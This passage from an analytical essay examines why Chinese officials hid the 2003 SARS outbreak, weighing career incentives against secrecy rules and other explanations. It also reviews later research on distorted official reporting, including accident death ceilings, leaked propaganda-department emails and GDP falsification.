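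Local officials also began to overreact. They sealed off villages, apartment blocks and university campuses. Almost every village set up a roadside booth to examine people coming in. Beijing had quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May. Shanghai held travellers from badly affected regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms, and did so until 2 June, when the epidemic was nearly over.

Zeng had concluded in January that people caught SARS only through close contact with a patient who already had symptoms. If he was right, there was good reason to quarantine the contacts of known patients, who might fall ill within days, but little reason to quarantine everyone who arrived from Beijing. A cautious doctor might still have defended Shanghai's rule in April, when Beijing's case count was unreliable and travellers couldn't be sure whom they had met, but that argument was much weaker by late May.

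The officials' incentives explain the excess well. An official could lose his post over a case of SARS in his district, but he would face no penalty for a thousand unnecessary quarantines. The Institute of Medicine says that local officials found it safer to be overzealous than to look "soft". The same imbalance had once favoured factories over clinics, but the hard target was now the number of cases.

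The public could do little to correct either distortion. Police investigated 107 cases of people spreading SARS "rumours" by telephone or internet, and official reports suggest that some of these people had only passed on information to friends or colleagues. Someone could go to jail for mentioning a case in a text message, even though an official could now lose his job for hiding it. The central government therefore depended heavily on its inspectors.

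Openness was less dangerous than many officials had feared. Cao cites a survey in which Beijing residents gave the government an average score of 46 before 20 April and 74 afterwards. There was still some unrest. In late April, thousands of people in a town near Tianjin ransacked a building they believed would house SARS patients. The Institute of Medicine attributes the distrust behind such protests partly to the earlier secrecy.

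### What happened to Zhang Dejiang, Liu Qi and Meng Xuenong

Meng's government career continued after his dismissal, although a scholar in Beijing told the Los Angeles Times that dismissal from a Party post was "an unmistakable signal" that such a career was over. Within months he was a deputy director of the office building canals to carry water from southern China to the north. In 2007 he became acting governor of Shanxi, a coal-mining province, and he became governor the following January. He resigned in September 2008 after a dam holding back mine waste collapsed and killed more than 250 people. In 2010 the Party gave him another post in the capital.

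Liu Qi, who outranked Meng in Beijing, kept his post as the city's Party secretary until 2012 and headed the organizing committee of the 2008 Olympics. Zhang Dejiang, the Guangdong Party secretary who had silenced the province's newspapers, stayed there until 2007. He became a vice-premier in 2008, joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2012 and then chaired the National People's Congress for five years.

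If the Party was punishing concealment from superiors, that would explain why Zhang Dejiang kept his job and Meng lost his. Guangdong had misled the public but reported fairly well to the ministry, while Beijing had kept its figures from the Party centre. But Liu had more authority over Beijing than Meng did, and the Party put him in charge of the task force. Mulvenon says that Liu escaped punishment because of his close ties to Jiang Zemin, the previous general secretary. Rank may also have protected him. Liu and Zhang Dejiang both sat on the Politburo, unlike the two men the Party dismissed.

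An ambitious official could therefore have drawn the cynical lesson that concealment was dangerous for deputies but that anyone with a strong patron could survive it. Meng's return also suggested that the penalty for a senior man was about four years in a less prominent job, and that a fatal accident could damage his career as much as a cover-up had. A county health official had less reason to feel safe, because he had no friends on the Politburo and most of the 3,798 people punished in 2003 were presumably closer to his rank than to Meng's. Nobody seems to have asked officials at either level what they concluded.

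## How much of the silence career incentives explain

Chinese officials had a motive to hide SARS from their superiors, and Beijing's city government apparently did so. The motive did not necessarily cause the silence, since secrecy rules, orders from above, a disorganized health system and ignorance could also have kept officials quiet.

### What the proponents claim

Yanzhong Huang, the political scientist who wrote the account of Chinese politics in the Institute of Medicine's volume, gives the best-known version of the career explanation. He argues that officials answer only to the level above, which can pass them over for promotion, so they report conditions as better than they are. Their superiors have trouble detecting this because the public has no formal power to check on government agencies. But Huang attributes the silence toward the public mainly to a habit of secrecy and to the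 leaders' concern for growth and stability during the succession. He discusses career fears when explaining distorted reports to superiors, and his one example from SARS is Beijing's city government.

He added in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Dangerous Secrets* (2003), the transcript of a roundtable in Washington that May, that false figures make it harder for the national leaders to govern. But the figures also support those leaders' claim to rule, which depends on steady social and economic progress now that few people believe in communist ideology. The leaders therefore had some reason to tolerate flattering reports.

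Saich (2008), in *Dealing with Public Health Crises and Pandemics*, claims only that local officials had no incentive to report bad news until the centre clearly signalled that it wanted to hear it, whereas in Huang's version they lose by reporting it. An official with nothing to gain by reporting will probably still answer a direct question truthfully, but one with something to lose may not. The State Council asked about SARS on 2 April and got a false answer, which fits Huang's version better.

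Clark, who wrote in the summer of 2003 about the politics of the outbreak, thought the motive for the silence was money, since provinces competed fiercely for foreign investment. A governor might worry about investment for his province's sake, but investment also counted towards his reputation as a leader, so concern for the province is hard to separate from concern for his career.

Even the official Chinese press later agreed with much of this. *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (deLisle, 2004) cites articles from after the policy reversal that called the hiding and delaying of reports "habitual" and mentioned officials' fears for the local economy. These articles are weaker support than they seem, because the Party had just dismissed a mayor and a minister, and an explanation that blamed individual officials suited the leaders behind the dismissals.

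### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies something about who should have been kept in the dark and when the reporting should have improved.

| Explanation | Who should have been uninformed | When reporting should improve |
|---|---|---|
| Career incentives | Superiors, and anyone who might tell them | When exposure becomes likelier or concealment costlier |
| Secrecy rules and a disease law that did not list SARS | The public, other provinces and Hong Kong | When the ministry authorizes disclosure or lists the disease |
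| Instructions from the centre before the National People's Congress | The public, but not the centre | After the Congress closes on 18 March |
| Divided authority | Whoever belongs to a different organization | When one body takes charge |
| Medical uncertainty | Everyone, including the officials | As doctors learn more |

Obedience and self-protection overlap as explanations, since an official may obey an instruction to keep quiet because the person who gave it controls his next job. But they predict different things about upward reporting, because an obedient official tells his superior the truth, while one protecting himself may not.

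### Who knew and who did not

The secrecy rules fit what happened in Guangdong well. The ministry knew about the disease within weeks, while the public and Hong Kong's health department did not. The rules restricted what officials could tell outsiders but gave them no reason to deceive the ministry. The disease law, however, did not list SARS, so an official could legally leave it out of his routine reports to superiors. That might excuse an official who did not report SARS, but not one who reported a wrong total.

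Some evidence also points to instructions from above. Laurie Garrett, a Newsday reporter who spent six weeks in China that spring, spoke at a meeting recorded in the Brookings Institution's *China and SARS* (2003). She said all her sources told her that someone very high in the Party had decided to keep SARS quiet until after the Congress. She did not name the sources. Saich, citing the Washington Post, reports that on 9 March health ministry officials told the heads of Beijing's major hospitals about SARS and instructed them not to tell the media.

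These instructions explain why newspapers and hospital directors said nothing in March, but not why the city's figures stayed false for a month after the delegates had left, unless everyone was waiting for someone to cancel the order. No one has reported an instruction to keep the numbers from the Party centre, and the centre would have had little reason to give one.

By mid-April 2003, the national leaders had probably come to distrust the published count without knowing the real one. They sent several hundred people from hospital to hospital to register patients, which would have been a waste of effort if they already had the figures. Baekkeskov and Rubin's *Information Dilemmas and Blame-Avoidance Strategies*, however, treats that year's secrecy as the leadership's own way of avoiding blame. If the leaders did have the true count, the city did not deceive them, and Huang's example fails.

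Divided authority explains much of their ignorance. Garrett heard that competing laboratories, each hoping to patent a vaccine or a cure, refused to share samples. She also heard that Guangdong's health officials outranked the health minister in the Party and ignored him. They probably didn't outrank him, since he sat on the Central Committee, but the province's Party secretary, who sat on the Politburo, did.

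The official counts were always too low, but this is weak evidence that officials hid cases deliberately. A disorganized health system would also have produced low counts, because it loses track of patients and rarely invents them. Doctors who didn't recognize the disease would have had the same effect. According to the Institute of Medicine, Inner Mongolia's first SARS patient entered a hospital in Hohhot around 20 March, and his doctors did not diagnose him correctly until early April, so he would have been missing from the counts until then even if nobody had hidden him.

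Confusion and ignorance are weaker explanations for Beijing's silence in April. A retired surgeon knew of several times as many patients in three military hospitals as the ministry was reporting for the whole city. The city was also almost certainly missing patients in hospitals it ran itself, where the military was not an obstacle. Some of the concealment was deliberate. According to Clark, during a visit by WHO inspectors, at least 31 patients were driven around Beijing in ambulances and 40 more were moved from a military hospital to a hotel. However, this deception was aimed at foreigners, and Clark does not say who ordered it.

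### When the rewards changed

Guangdong's officials kept quiet in January, held press conferences on 11 February and silenced the newspapers again on 23 February. The same secrecy law applied throughout, so it cannot explain these changes, and it evidently left officials some choice. Before the press conferences, millions of text messages had made silence nearly useless. This fits the idea that officials disclose what they can no longer hide, but it also fits an honest wish to calm people down.

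The Party raised the penalty for concealment in April, but the ministry added SARS to the list of reportable diseases at about the same time, and inspectors were already touring the hospitals. Reporting improved, but nobody can tell which of these three changes was responsible. The secrecy law did not change. deLisle notes that proposals to remove its criminal penalties for people who released accurate health information without permission had made no progress by 2004. Reporting therefore improved without a more liberal law, though the ministry's permission made the new figures legal to publish.

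Some delays continued even after cases were public. Liu describes five cases in one family in Ningxia, a remote region in the north-west. A local newspaper reported them on 12 April. The ministry listed no infections there on 15 April, one on 20 April and all five only on 24 April, a week after the order against under-reporting. Provincial news outlets had also left the cases out, so somebody in Ningxia may have wanted to hide them at first. But withholding them had little obvious benefit once they had appeared in print and the penalties had gone up, so slow paperwork is a likelier explanation for the delay after the order.

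The use of quarantine is clearer evidence that incentives mattered. The Institute of Medicine points out that the 1989 disease law already allowed local governments to take emergency measures. They made little use of this power until the central government threatened local officials' jobs, and within weeks they were using it heavily. Fear of the disease explains some of the quarantines, but not those that continued when the epidemic was nearly over.

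This shows that officials could move very fast once they knew what the centre would punish. It supports Saich's point about signals more than Huang's. Officials who overreacted in May because they feared for their posts may have kept quiet in March out of the same fear, or because nobody had told them that SARS mattered.

### The army had no mayor to please

Military hospitals were at least as secretive as the city's hospitals, and for longer, even though army doctors and their commanders were outside the system that evaluated local cadres. This suggests that the system was not the main cause of the silence. Fewsmith thinks the army began to release information only after the dismissals of 20 April, and perhaps not immediately. He attributes its silence to a long tradition of independence and secrecy.

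Army officers want promotion too, but the health ministry and the city had no say in their promotions. For career fears to explain the army's conduct, the hospitals would have to have hidden their patients from their own commanders, and no published account records whether they did. If the commanders knew, nobody was deceiving a superior, and the army and the civilian authorities were just not sharing information. Since army hospitals held many of Beijing's missing patients, this considerably reduces how much of the gap the mayor's or the Party secretary's ambitions could explain.

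### The missing evidence

No known performance contract mentioned SARS or anything like it before April 2003. Proponents of the career explanation can reply that a superior did not need a scorecard to hold an outbreak against someone. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory flexible enough to explain both an official who hides an outbreak because he fears for his career and one who reports it because he fears exposure. Guangdong's officials told the ministry about their outbreak, while Beijing's did not tell the Party centre the size of theirs, although both groups depended on the centre for their next posts. One can find reasons for the difference, such as Beijing's position as host of the Congress, but only by working backwards from what each group did.

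Direct evidence of motive is also scarce. Huang attributes the distorted reports to officials' fear for their promotion prospects, but in that passage he quotes no official who handled SARS and cites only a 1993 book on the point. Huang, Saich and Fewsmith all rely on the Washington Post's John Pomfret for important parts of the story, and Pomfret's key sources are anonymous. The three scholars' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had his own informants.

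No study has measured the effect of career prospects on SARS reporting. One could count the days between each province's first case and that case's appearance in the national figures, then compare the delays under leaders who could still hope for promotion with those under leaders about to retire. But there were only 31 provincial units, and many had few cases or none before 17 April. Hospital records would also have to show when the first patient fell ill. The comparison might well be inconclusive.

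Career fears best explain why the city did not give the Party centre a true count for its own hospitals in late March and early April. None of the rival explanations accounts for that failure very well. Secrecy rules and the fear of panic are enough to explain Guangdong's silence toward the public, even if ambition contributed to it. Medical uncertainty explains most of what went wrong in January. Putting a percentage on any of this would be false precision.

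### HIV in Henan and influenza in 2009

Officials were also silent about a slower epidemic in Henan, in central China, which had neither the unfamiliar virus nor the Party Congress of the SARS outbreak. Villagers there caught HIV in the 1990s by selling blood and plasma. Gail Henderson, a medical sociologist, told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that medical journals carried evidence of infected donors as early as 1995, but foreign newspapers took up the story only at the end of 2001. Doctors already had a test for HIV, and the six-year delay was too long for a leadership transition to explain.

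The size of the epidemic was still disputed long afterwards. Saich cites a United Nations estimate of 55,000 infected donors, and also Zhang Ke, a Chinese AIDS specialist, who thought Henan alone could have had more than 170,000, with another 130,000 people infected by hospital transfusions.

A silence that long must have had a lasting cause. Career incentives and secrecy rules are both candidates, and the Henan case gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Later events, however, favour Saich's version. Provincial leaders quickly followed Jiang Zemin's example when he gave children polio vaccine in public, but local leaders did not follow Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao when they visited AIDS patients. They seem to have judged that the centre would insist on vaccination but not on action against AIDS.

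Henderson warned against drawing conclusions about China from any of this. She said that few governments, rich or poor, had been immediately open about HIV, and that Americans were applying a double standard. She was right that the comparison should include other countries. Her point makes Henan less unusual, but its officials were still not forthcoming.

Career incentives make it harder to explain why China reported openly on the 2009 influenza pandemic from the start. Lv, Luo and Duckett (2021) find in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* that the reforms after SARS had not changed local leaders' ordinary incentives. Baekkeskov and Rubin argue that national leaders had learned from SARS that secrecy could bring them more blame than openness, and that in 2009 they publicly put health experts and agencies in charge so that these would take the criticism if anything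 went wrong.

An obvious objection is that the 2009 virus came from abroad, so a mayor who reported an imported case admitted to very little. Baekkeskov and Rubin answer that people could have blamed the border authorities, but that blame would not have fallen on mayors. Their better answer is the H7N9 bird flu of 2013, which began among poultry workers inside China. WHO's director-general also thanked China for sharing information about that outbreak. So national policy on openness can change while local leaders are still judged on growth and order. But much of Baekkeskov and Rubin's evidence comes from reports by the state news agency Xinhua, which show what the national government chose to publish but don't show how promptly counties told their prefectures.

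### Whether citizens would have caught it

Huang concedes that officials everywhere distort their reports. He argues that democracies suffer less from this because they have "decentralized oversight", in which citizens' groups watch government agencies and complain when something is wrong. This raises the chance of exposure and lets national leaders hear about problems without inspecting every office.

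The SARS outbreak offers some support for this, even though Chinese citizens had no formal right to check on officials. A survey cited by the Institute of Medicine found that 41 per cent of urban residents had heard about the disease unofficially before officials spoke openly about it. Text messages about it circulated before Guangdong held its press conferences, and a retired surgeon wrote his letter before the leaders reversed course in April. Saich doubts that they would have done so without outside pressure, in which he includes WHO and a business summit and Rolling Stones concert that did not take place as planned.

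But some undemocratic governments handled SARS well in 2003. Clark points out that Vietnam's Communist government responded quickly and that Singapore, which fitted some people in home quarantine with electronic anklets, handled the crisis best. This is good evidence that a country can contain SARS without free elections, but much weaker evidence about reporting, because the virus reached both countries from outside and local officials did not have to admit to months of silence.

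Elected governments also hide diseases. In January 2004, Thailand's elected government denied for weeks that the country's poultry had bird flu before confirming it. Protecting a large chicken trade was reason enough to hide the disease, even without pressure from a promotion committee. Voters make it more likely that someone will expose a cover-up, but they can also punish a politician for the outbreak itself, which gives him a reason to hide it that a Chinese governor does not have.

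## Measurements of distorted reporting by Chinese officials since 2004

Since 2004, researchers have measured distortion in reports that Chinese officials send to their superiors by checking them against other evidence, such as electricity use or, in one case, the officials' own leaked emails. Nobody has measured how career prospects affected the reporting of SARS, and most of the evidence on distortion comes from the years after the outbreak. It can show how officials behave when their careers depend on what they report, but not what anyone in Guangdong or Beijing did in 2003.

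### Provinces just below their death ceilings

In January 2004, half a year after SARS died out, the State Council ordered targets for accidental deaths. The State Administration of Work Safety, the national regulator, then gave every province "death ceilings", yearly limits on deaths in coal mines, on the roads, in fires and so on. Exceeding a ceiling could hold up an official's promotion. The provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, published the figures alongside the ceilings.

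In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) collected these figures for 2005 to 2012. Reported deaths fell by about 45 per cent over the period, which made the programme look like a great success. To find out whether officials had adjusted the numbers, they used a density test, which checks for a suspicious gap in the figures on one side of a limit.

The test works because luck decides whether a province finishes the year just above or just below its ceiling. A province with a ceiling of 3,000 deaths can't control whether it has 2,990 or 3,010. If nobody manipulates the figures, about as many provinces should finish slightly above their ceilings as slightly below. Researchers divide each province's deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 means the province hit the limit exactly. They count the provinces in each narrow band of ratios, fit one curve to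 the bands below 1 and another to the bands above it, and check whether the two curves meet at 1.

For all accidental deaths together, results just below the ceiling were roughly 15 times as common as results just above it. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times (the z-statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, was −4.23). The other categories of death all had a significant drop at the ceiling too.

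Fisman and Wang repeated the test on deaths up to the end of September, using three quarters of the annual ceiling as the limit, and found a drop only for coal mining. In the other categories, the drop appeared in the last three months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling. A safety campaign in December might have saved lives, but it could hardly have stopped the count just a few deaths short of the ceiling, because the average province had about 2,960 accidental deaths a year, most of them on the roads, and a total of that size varies by about 50 through chance alone.

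Officials could get under the ceiling by reclassifying deaths, without inventing a number. A Chinese newspaper reported in 2007 that a death counted as a road death only if it happened within seven days of the crash, and was attributed to natural causes after that. Officials near their limit therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for a week. It was also unclear whether deaths at unlicensed firms counted as workplace deaths. In 2007 the regulator said in a note that they did, but the note had no legal force.

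### How much safer China became

The density test shows that officials manipulated the figures near the ceiling, but it gives little indication of how many deaths they hid in total. A province that is 20 deaths over its limit has to reclassify only 20 to meet it, which is a tiny part of a 45 per cent fall.

Fisman and Wang stress that they cannot rule out a real improvement in safety, because they had no independent count of accidents and no reliable data on industrial output or safety spending. Provinces reported on average 6 per cent fewer deaths than their overall ceilings allowed, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. An official who only wanted to avoid punishment had little reason to report a number so far below the ceiling, especially as a low number one year led to a lower ceiling the next. But he may have hidden more deaths than he needed to, for fear that a total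 just under the ceiling would attract auditors.

The reported death rates are also suspiciously low. In 2005 China reported 7.6 road deaths per 100,000 people, about half the American rate, and a workplace death rate almost the same as America's, even though China was much poorer and had a large mining industry. Undercounting on that scale probably began before the ceilings, so they can't account for all of it.

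Some provinces put similar pressure on their cities through "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion unless they stayed within their own ceilings. Guangdong, still under Zhang Dejiang, adopted the first such rule in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial units had one by mid-2015. In provinces that introduced the rule during the study period, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19 per cent. The effect is large but significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it is weaker still across all provinces.

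Even a solid result would have had two possible explanations. The rule may have made city officials work harder on safety, or it may have given them the same interest in a low death count as their provincial superiors. Fisman and Wang suspect that the rule helped the two levels collude. They also point out that the central government may not have minded. If its main aim was to reduce public discontent, announcing another fall in deaths was useful whether or not deaths had fallen.

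The test cannot show motive either. Fisman and Wang mention a similar study of New York school examinations, which attributed altered marks to teachers' wish to help their pupils rather than to concern for their own evaluations. That explanation is not very plausible for death ceilings, because only the officials gained from a low figure, but the link to promotion is still inferred from the rules.

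Gao (2015), in *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System*, argues that some gaming of targets is benign and some sacrifices the public interest, so researchers should not treat it all alike. She finds that the pernicious kind arises when superiors impose targets for results and strongly reward officials for meeting them. Officials then have almost no choice but to misrepresent their performance, even though they know the harm it does. By this standard, keeping a crash victim in intensive care for a week is fairly harmless gaming, and may save him. Leaving deaths at an unlicensed workshop out of the count is worse, because the workshop stays open.

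### What one prefecture left out of its reports

Every province had to report a number under the death ceilings, so those numbers show little about omission. The best measurement of omission comes from an archive of emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China.

Propaganda departments monitor public opinion as well as trying to shape it. This one searched the internet for complaints about local affairs and summarized them in regular reports, sending some to the province and keeping others for the prefecture. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, found 643 of these reports in the archive, containing 3,423 complaints. They could therefore see both what the prefecture knew and what it passed on. That evidence is missing for Beijing in March 2003.

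Their main analysis covers January to November 2014. After removing duplicates, they had 1,412 complaints, of which the prefecture had forwarded 590 to the province. The table shows how the share forwarded varied with whom the complaint accused. The last row is calculated from their totals.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
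| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution or bad roads | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

The prefecture was about half as likely to pass on an accusation against itself as a complaint about a smelly rubbish depot. It was more willing to report wrongdoing by counties, but this depended on its patronage ties to them. Pan and Chen looked up where the 14 members of the prefecture's top Party body had grown up or worked, and counted a county as connected if at least two members had a link to it. By this measure, half of the 12 counties and districts were connected.

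Two complaints about violence illustrate the difference. In one county, people accused a police chief of using torture to extract confessions, and the prefecture told the province. In another, people said that about ten city enforcement officers had beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a conference on social stability. The prefecture did not tell the province about that complaint.

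Accusations against the prefecture were 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province, even after Pan and Chen used a regression to allow for the possibility that the prefecture was filtering out complaints that were trivial, unreliable or outside the province's responsibility. The effect of ties to a county was about 11 points, but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the evidence that leaders protected their friends is weaker than the evidence that they protected themselves. Complaints that affected many people were also much less likely to reach the province than complaints from one person or household. One would expect the opposite if the department had been picking out the most important complaints.

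The department did not check whether complaints were true, and Pan and Chen could not check either. Prefecture leaders who knew that an accusation against them was false may have seen nothing wrong with leaving it out. This might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Why officials preferred to leave things out

The prefecture rarely falsified anything. It could delete complaints only from the websites it ran, which carried 16 per cent of them. Most of the others stayed on national websites, where anyone in the provincial government could have read them. Apparently nobody there looked often enough to deter the prefecture. A channel that bypasses local officials is of little use if their superiors lack the time or staff to follow it.

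The department's regular reports also protected it. The reports contained real complaints, so the department was doing what the rules required, and an inspector would have found no false statements in them. To prove that something was missing, he would have had to collect the complaints again. Omission was therefore safer than falsification, as the earlier formula would predict.

The head of the department also had little reason to be frank with the province, because his next promotion depended on the prefecture's leaders and not on the provincial propaganda department. Officials in the health bureaus were in much the same position. In 2016 the prefecture's Party secretary joined the province's top Party body. By the end of that year Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture's leaders.

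The emails cover only one prefecture and do not record what its leaders told the province by telephone or in person, so the province may have known more about the accusations than the archive shows. Pan and Chen reply that other channels should have made concealment riskier and therefore rarer, which makes it striking that they still found it. They also cannot prove that the archive is genuine, though its size and messiness make forgery very unlikely.

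The study is good evidence that officials hide what threatens them, but it cannot show how much they would hide if only their careers were at stake. Many of the complaints were about embezzlement, illegal land seizures or violence, for which an official could go to prison as well as miss a promotion.

### Inflated growth and the approach of retirement

Officials themselves have long distrusted growth figures. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, called GDP figures "man-made", according to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007. He preferred to judge the economy of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, by its electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, argues that the problem is severe partly because other sources of information, such as media exposure, are lacking.

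Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats*, based a test on Li's remark. He subtracted growth in electricity consumption from GDP growth in 30 provinces between 2000 and 2009. The two normally move together, but officials have more reason to inflate GDP than electricity use because GDP gets more public attention. The gap was about one percentage point wider in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor. Quarterly figures gave a similar result.

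One point could lift a middling province well up the rankings, but most of the yearly estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The extra growth may also have been real, if leaders stimulated parts of the economy that use little electricity just before they left their posts. The effect remained when Wallace controlled for the size of the service sector. He could not tell whether the outgoing or the incoming leader was responsible, and he suggests that some statisticians may have inflated growth out of respect for a departing boss.

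Ni and Jiang (2024), in *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, studied 277 cities between 2003 and 2013. They estimated each city's real growth from bank loans, electricity, freight and night-time light, and treated the rest of its reported growth as false. To check the method, they searched the news for exposed cases of falsification. The 41 cities named in the press overstated growth by an average of 4.3 percentage points on this measure, compared with 1.7 points for cities in provinces without any scandal. Overstatement was lowest in a Party secretary's first year in a city and peaked around his fourth.

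Officials who run a city are seldom promoted to the next rank once they are 58. Ni and Jiang found that overstatement was fairly low under Party secretaries younger than 47, higher under those between 47 and 57, and much lower under those 58 or older. Officials aged 57 and 59 run similar cities with similar statistics bureaus, but the older one has little chance of promotion. This is among the most direct evidence that the prospect of promotion, and not just habit or a wish to please, affects what Chinese officials report.

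The evidence is not conclusive, though. Only about 5 per cent of the observations are from cities with a secretary of 58 or older. Bank loans make up nearly half of the estimate of real growth, and in 2009, when the government greatly expanded credit, the estimate exceeded the growth that cities had reported. Ni and Jiang also estimate that each secretary falsifies less as he grows older, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that overstatement rises during his first four years in a post, since he is also ageing during those years. They found no pattern for mayors.

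*Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared official growth figures with night lights and found that exaggeration peaks in the last year of a city leader's first term. It also increases when the leader's rivals do well, and it seems to improve the leader's chances of promotion. *Target-based GDP manipulation* (Gong, Shen and Chen, 2025) found that prefectures adjusted their figures to reach growth targets, but that they have done so less over time. The paper attributes this decline partly to superiors, who gave growth less weight in evaluations and made the targets less strict.

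Wallace suggests that officials may inflate growth simply to be sure they have done everything they can. This could reconcile these results with the studies that found no effect of growth on the promotion of city leaders. The mayors in Suárez Serrato and colleagues' study may have understated their birth rates for the same reason.

The pressure also increases further down the hierarchy. According to SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a brief from a China research centre at Stanford University, provinces typically set growth targets above the national one, and cities often set theirs higher still. Ni and Jiang calculate that reported growth between 1999 and 2016 averaged 9.3 per cent for the country, 11.1 per cent for provinces and 11.7 per cent for prefectures. Some of these figures must have been exaggerated, because the parts can't all have grown faster than the whole.

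### The accident veto of 2018

For many years, a serious workplace accident damaged a local leader's career but did not end it. In 2018, most provinces made workplace safety a veto target. Chen, He, Liu and Li-An Zhou (2025) studied how this changed leaders' behaviour after an accident. SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials* summarizes their results.

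They looked at accidents that killed at least three people in any of 276 cities between 2015 and 2022, and compared the 28 days before each accident with the 28 days after. Before the reform, registrations of new firms rose by 9.7 per cent after an accident and environmental penalties by 2.8 per cent. Local leaders were evidently trying to make up for the accident with good results elsewhere. Some of the effort was cosmetic, since the new firms had less capital than usual and officials had probably just hurried applications through. But sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored factories also fell, so part of the effort was real. Younger mayors and those with better prospects did the most.

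After the reform, both effects disappeared. A leader who had already lost his promotion apparently saw no point in trying, an attitude Chinese officials call "lying flat". There were also far fewer accidents by then, so a smaller effect would have been harder to detect.

The number of major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. SCCEI credits the reform with this, but the comparison of the days before and after an accident is not evidence of why there were fewer accidents. China's COVID-19 restrictions closed factories and building sites for parts of those years. Accidents may also have been declining anyway, but if they had continued to fall by 8 per cent a year, the rate at which reported deaths fell under the death ceilings, there would have been about 147 in 2022, far more than 39.

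Misreporting could explain some of the difference. Under the earlier formula, the veto gave officials more reason to hide an accident unless the penalty for concealment rose just as much. The limit of three deaths gives them another reason to misreport. If two workers die at once and a third dies in hospital, a mayor's career may depend on the cause the doctor records for the third death.

Accidents that kill several people, however, are hard to hide, because they leave bodies, witnesses and angry families. Under the death ceilings, deaths in accidents of this size showed one of the smallest jumps in the density test, which suggests that officials manipulated them less than other deaths. Fisman and Wang mention a mining company that tried to force victims' families to keep quiet about a collapse. They see the fact that the press found out as a sign that such cover-ups are difficult, but the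 press can report only the ones that fail. Officials also had less reason to hide an accident then, because one accident rarely pushed a province over its ceiling, whereas after 2018 a single accident could end a mayor's hopes.

Part of the fall from 223 to 39 is probably real, but these figures cannot show how much. Anyone with the full accident register could look for signs of manipulation by counting accidents recorded as killing exactly two people. If officials were keeping the third death off the record, accidents with two recorded deaths should have increased after 2018, or at least declined much less than those with three.

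### An epidemic without a ceiling

In December 2002, no official in Guangdong had a target limiting pneumonia cases, so several of these results do not apply directly to the start of SARS. Gao's explanation for harmful gaming does not fit either, because it depends on targets.

The leaked emails are the closest parallel. The prefecture had no quota of complaints to stay under and no rules on which ones to pass on, so it chose what to mention and left out much of what reflected badly on its leaders. A health bureau with a few strange cases of pneumonia had the same freedom. But an outbreak is not a crime, and an official who reports one early can expect help and perhaps some credit. He should have less to hide than a leader whom villagers accuse of stealing their land, so the 22 per cent figure probably understates how often a prefecture would report an outbreak.

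Reclassification is a closer parallel to the reporting of SARS. A crash victim who died on the eighth day was not counted as a road death, and a SARS patient whom doctors still called a suspected case was not counted as confirmed. In both cases officials could lower the count without lying about any individual.

Hiding cases of an infectious disease also does more harm than hiding accidents, because a hidden SARS patient can infect a whole ward, while leaving a road death out of a province's figures does not cause another crash the next day.

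The veto study also suggests that if a leader lost his chance of promotion as soon as an outbreak became known, he would have a reason to hide it at first and little reason to work hard at containing it once it was out. City leaders with nothing left to gain seem to have stopped trying after an accident, when the damage was already done, but in an epidemic most of the damage would still be ahead.

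By May 2003 SARS had something like a ceiling, because the responsibility pledges in effect set an official's limit at zero. The evidence from the death ceilings therefore applies much better to this stage of the outbreak than to its beginning, and it gives good reason to suspect that some officials adjusted their counts. The density test could not confirm this, because most Chinese counties really had no SARS cases and would have reported zero anyway.

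## Reporting reforms after SARS and the test of COVID-19

On 1 January 2004, six months after SARS died out, China launched an online system through which hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre. Until then, according to Lv and colleagues, routine disease figures had moved up once a month, one level at a time. Now an office in each hospital, usually its public health department, enters the case, and local and national health authorities can see it immediately. The central government wanted to stop local governments from hiding outbreaks as they had hidden SARS. Later that year the legislature amended the infectious disease law to give the system a legal basis and to punish officials who concealed, delayed or falsified reports.

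### How the online system could fail

Someone in the hospital still had to enter cases into the online system. The national centre ran the system, but it could not give orders to hospitals or even to its own local branches, whose staff depended on local leaders for their careers. The law required hospitals to report outbreaks but not to do so online, so a hospital that telephoned the district instead broke no law. A 2015 national standard gave hospitals two hours to enter an unknown infectious disease, but it was not binding.

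A second reform gave local governments more power over the same reports. Health authorities had struggled during SARS to manage an emergency that involved many other departments, so the Emergency Response Law of 2007 put local governments in charge of every emergency below the most serious of four grades. Local governments directed disease surveillance, chose the grade and decided when to warn the public, while the national health authorities could only advise. This gave city governments control over the people who entered information into the reporting system, which had been designed to bypass local governments.

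In 2018 inspectors from the national legislature warned of weak coordination between departments and weak disease control at the grassroots (Yang, 2026, *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*). But in spring 2019 Gao Fu, the director of the national disease control centre, said he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again. That July the National Health Commission, which had replaced the Ministry of Health, rehearsed its response to an imported coronavirus.

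### Wuhan, 26 December 2019 to 20 January 2020

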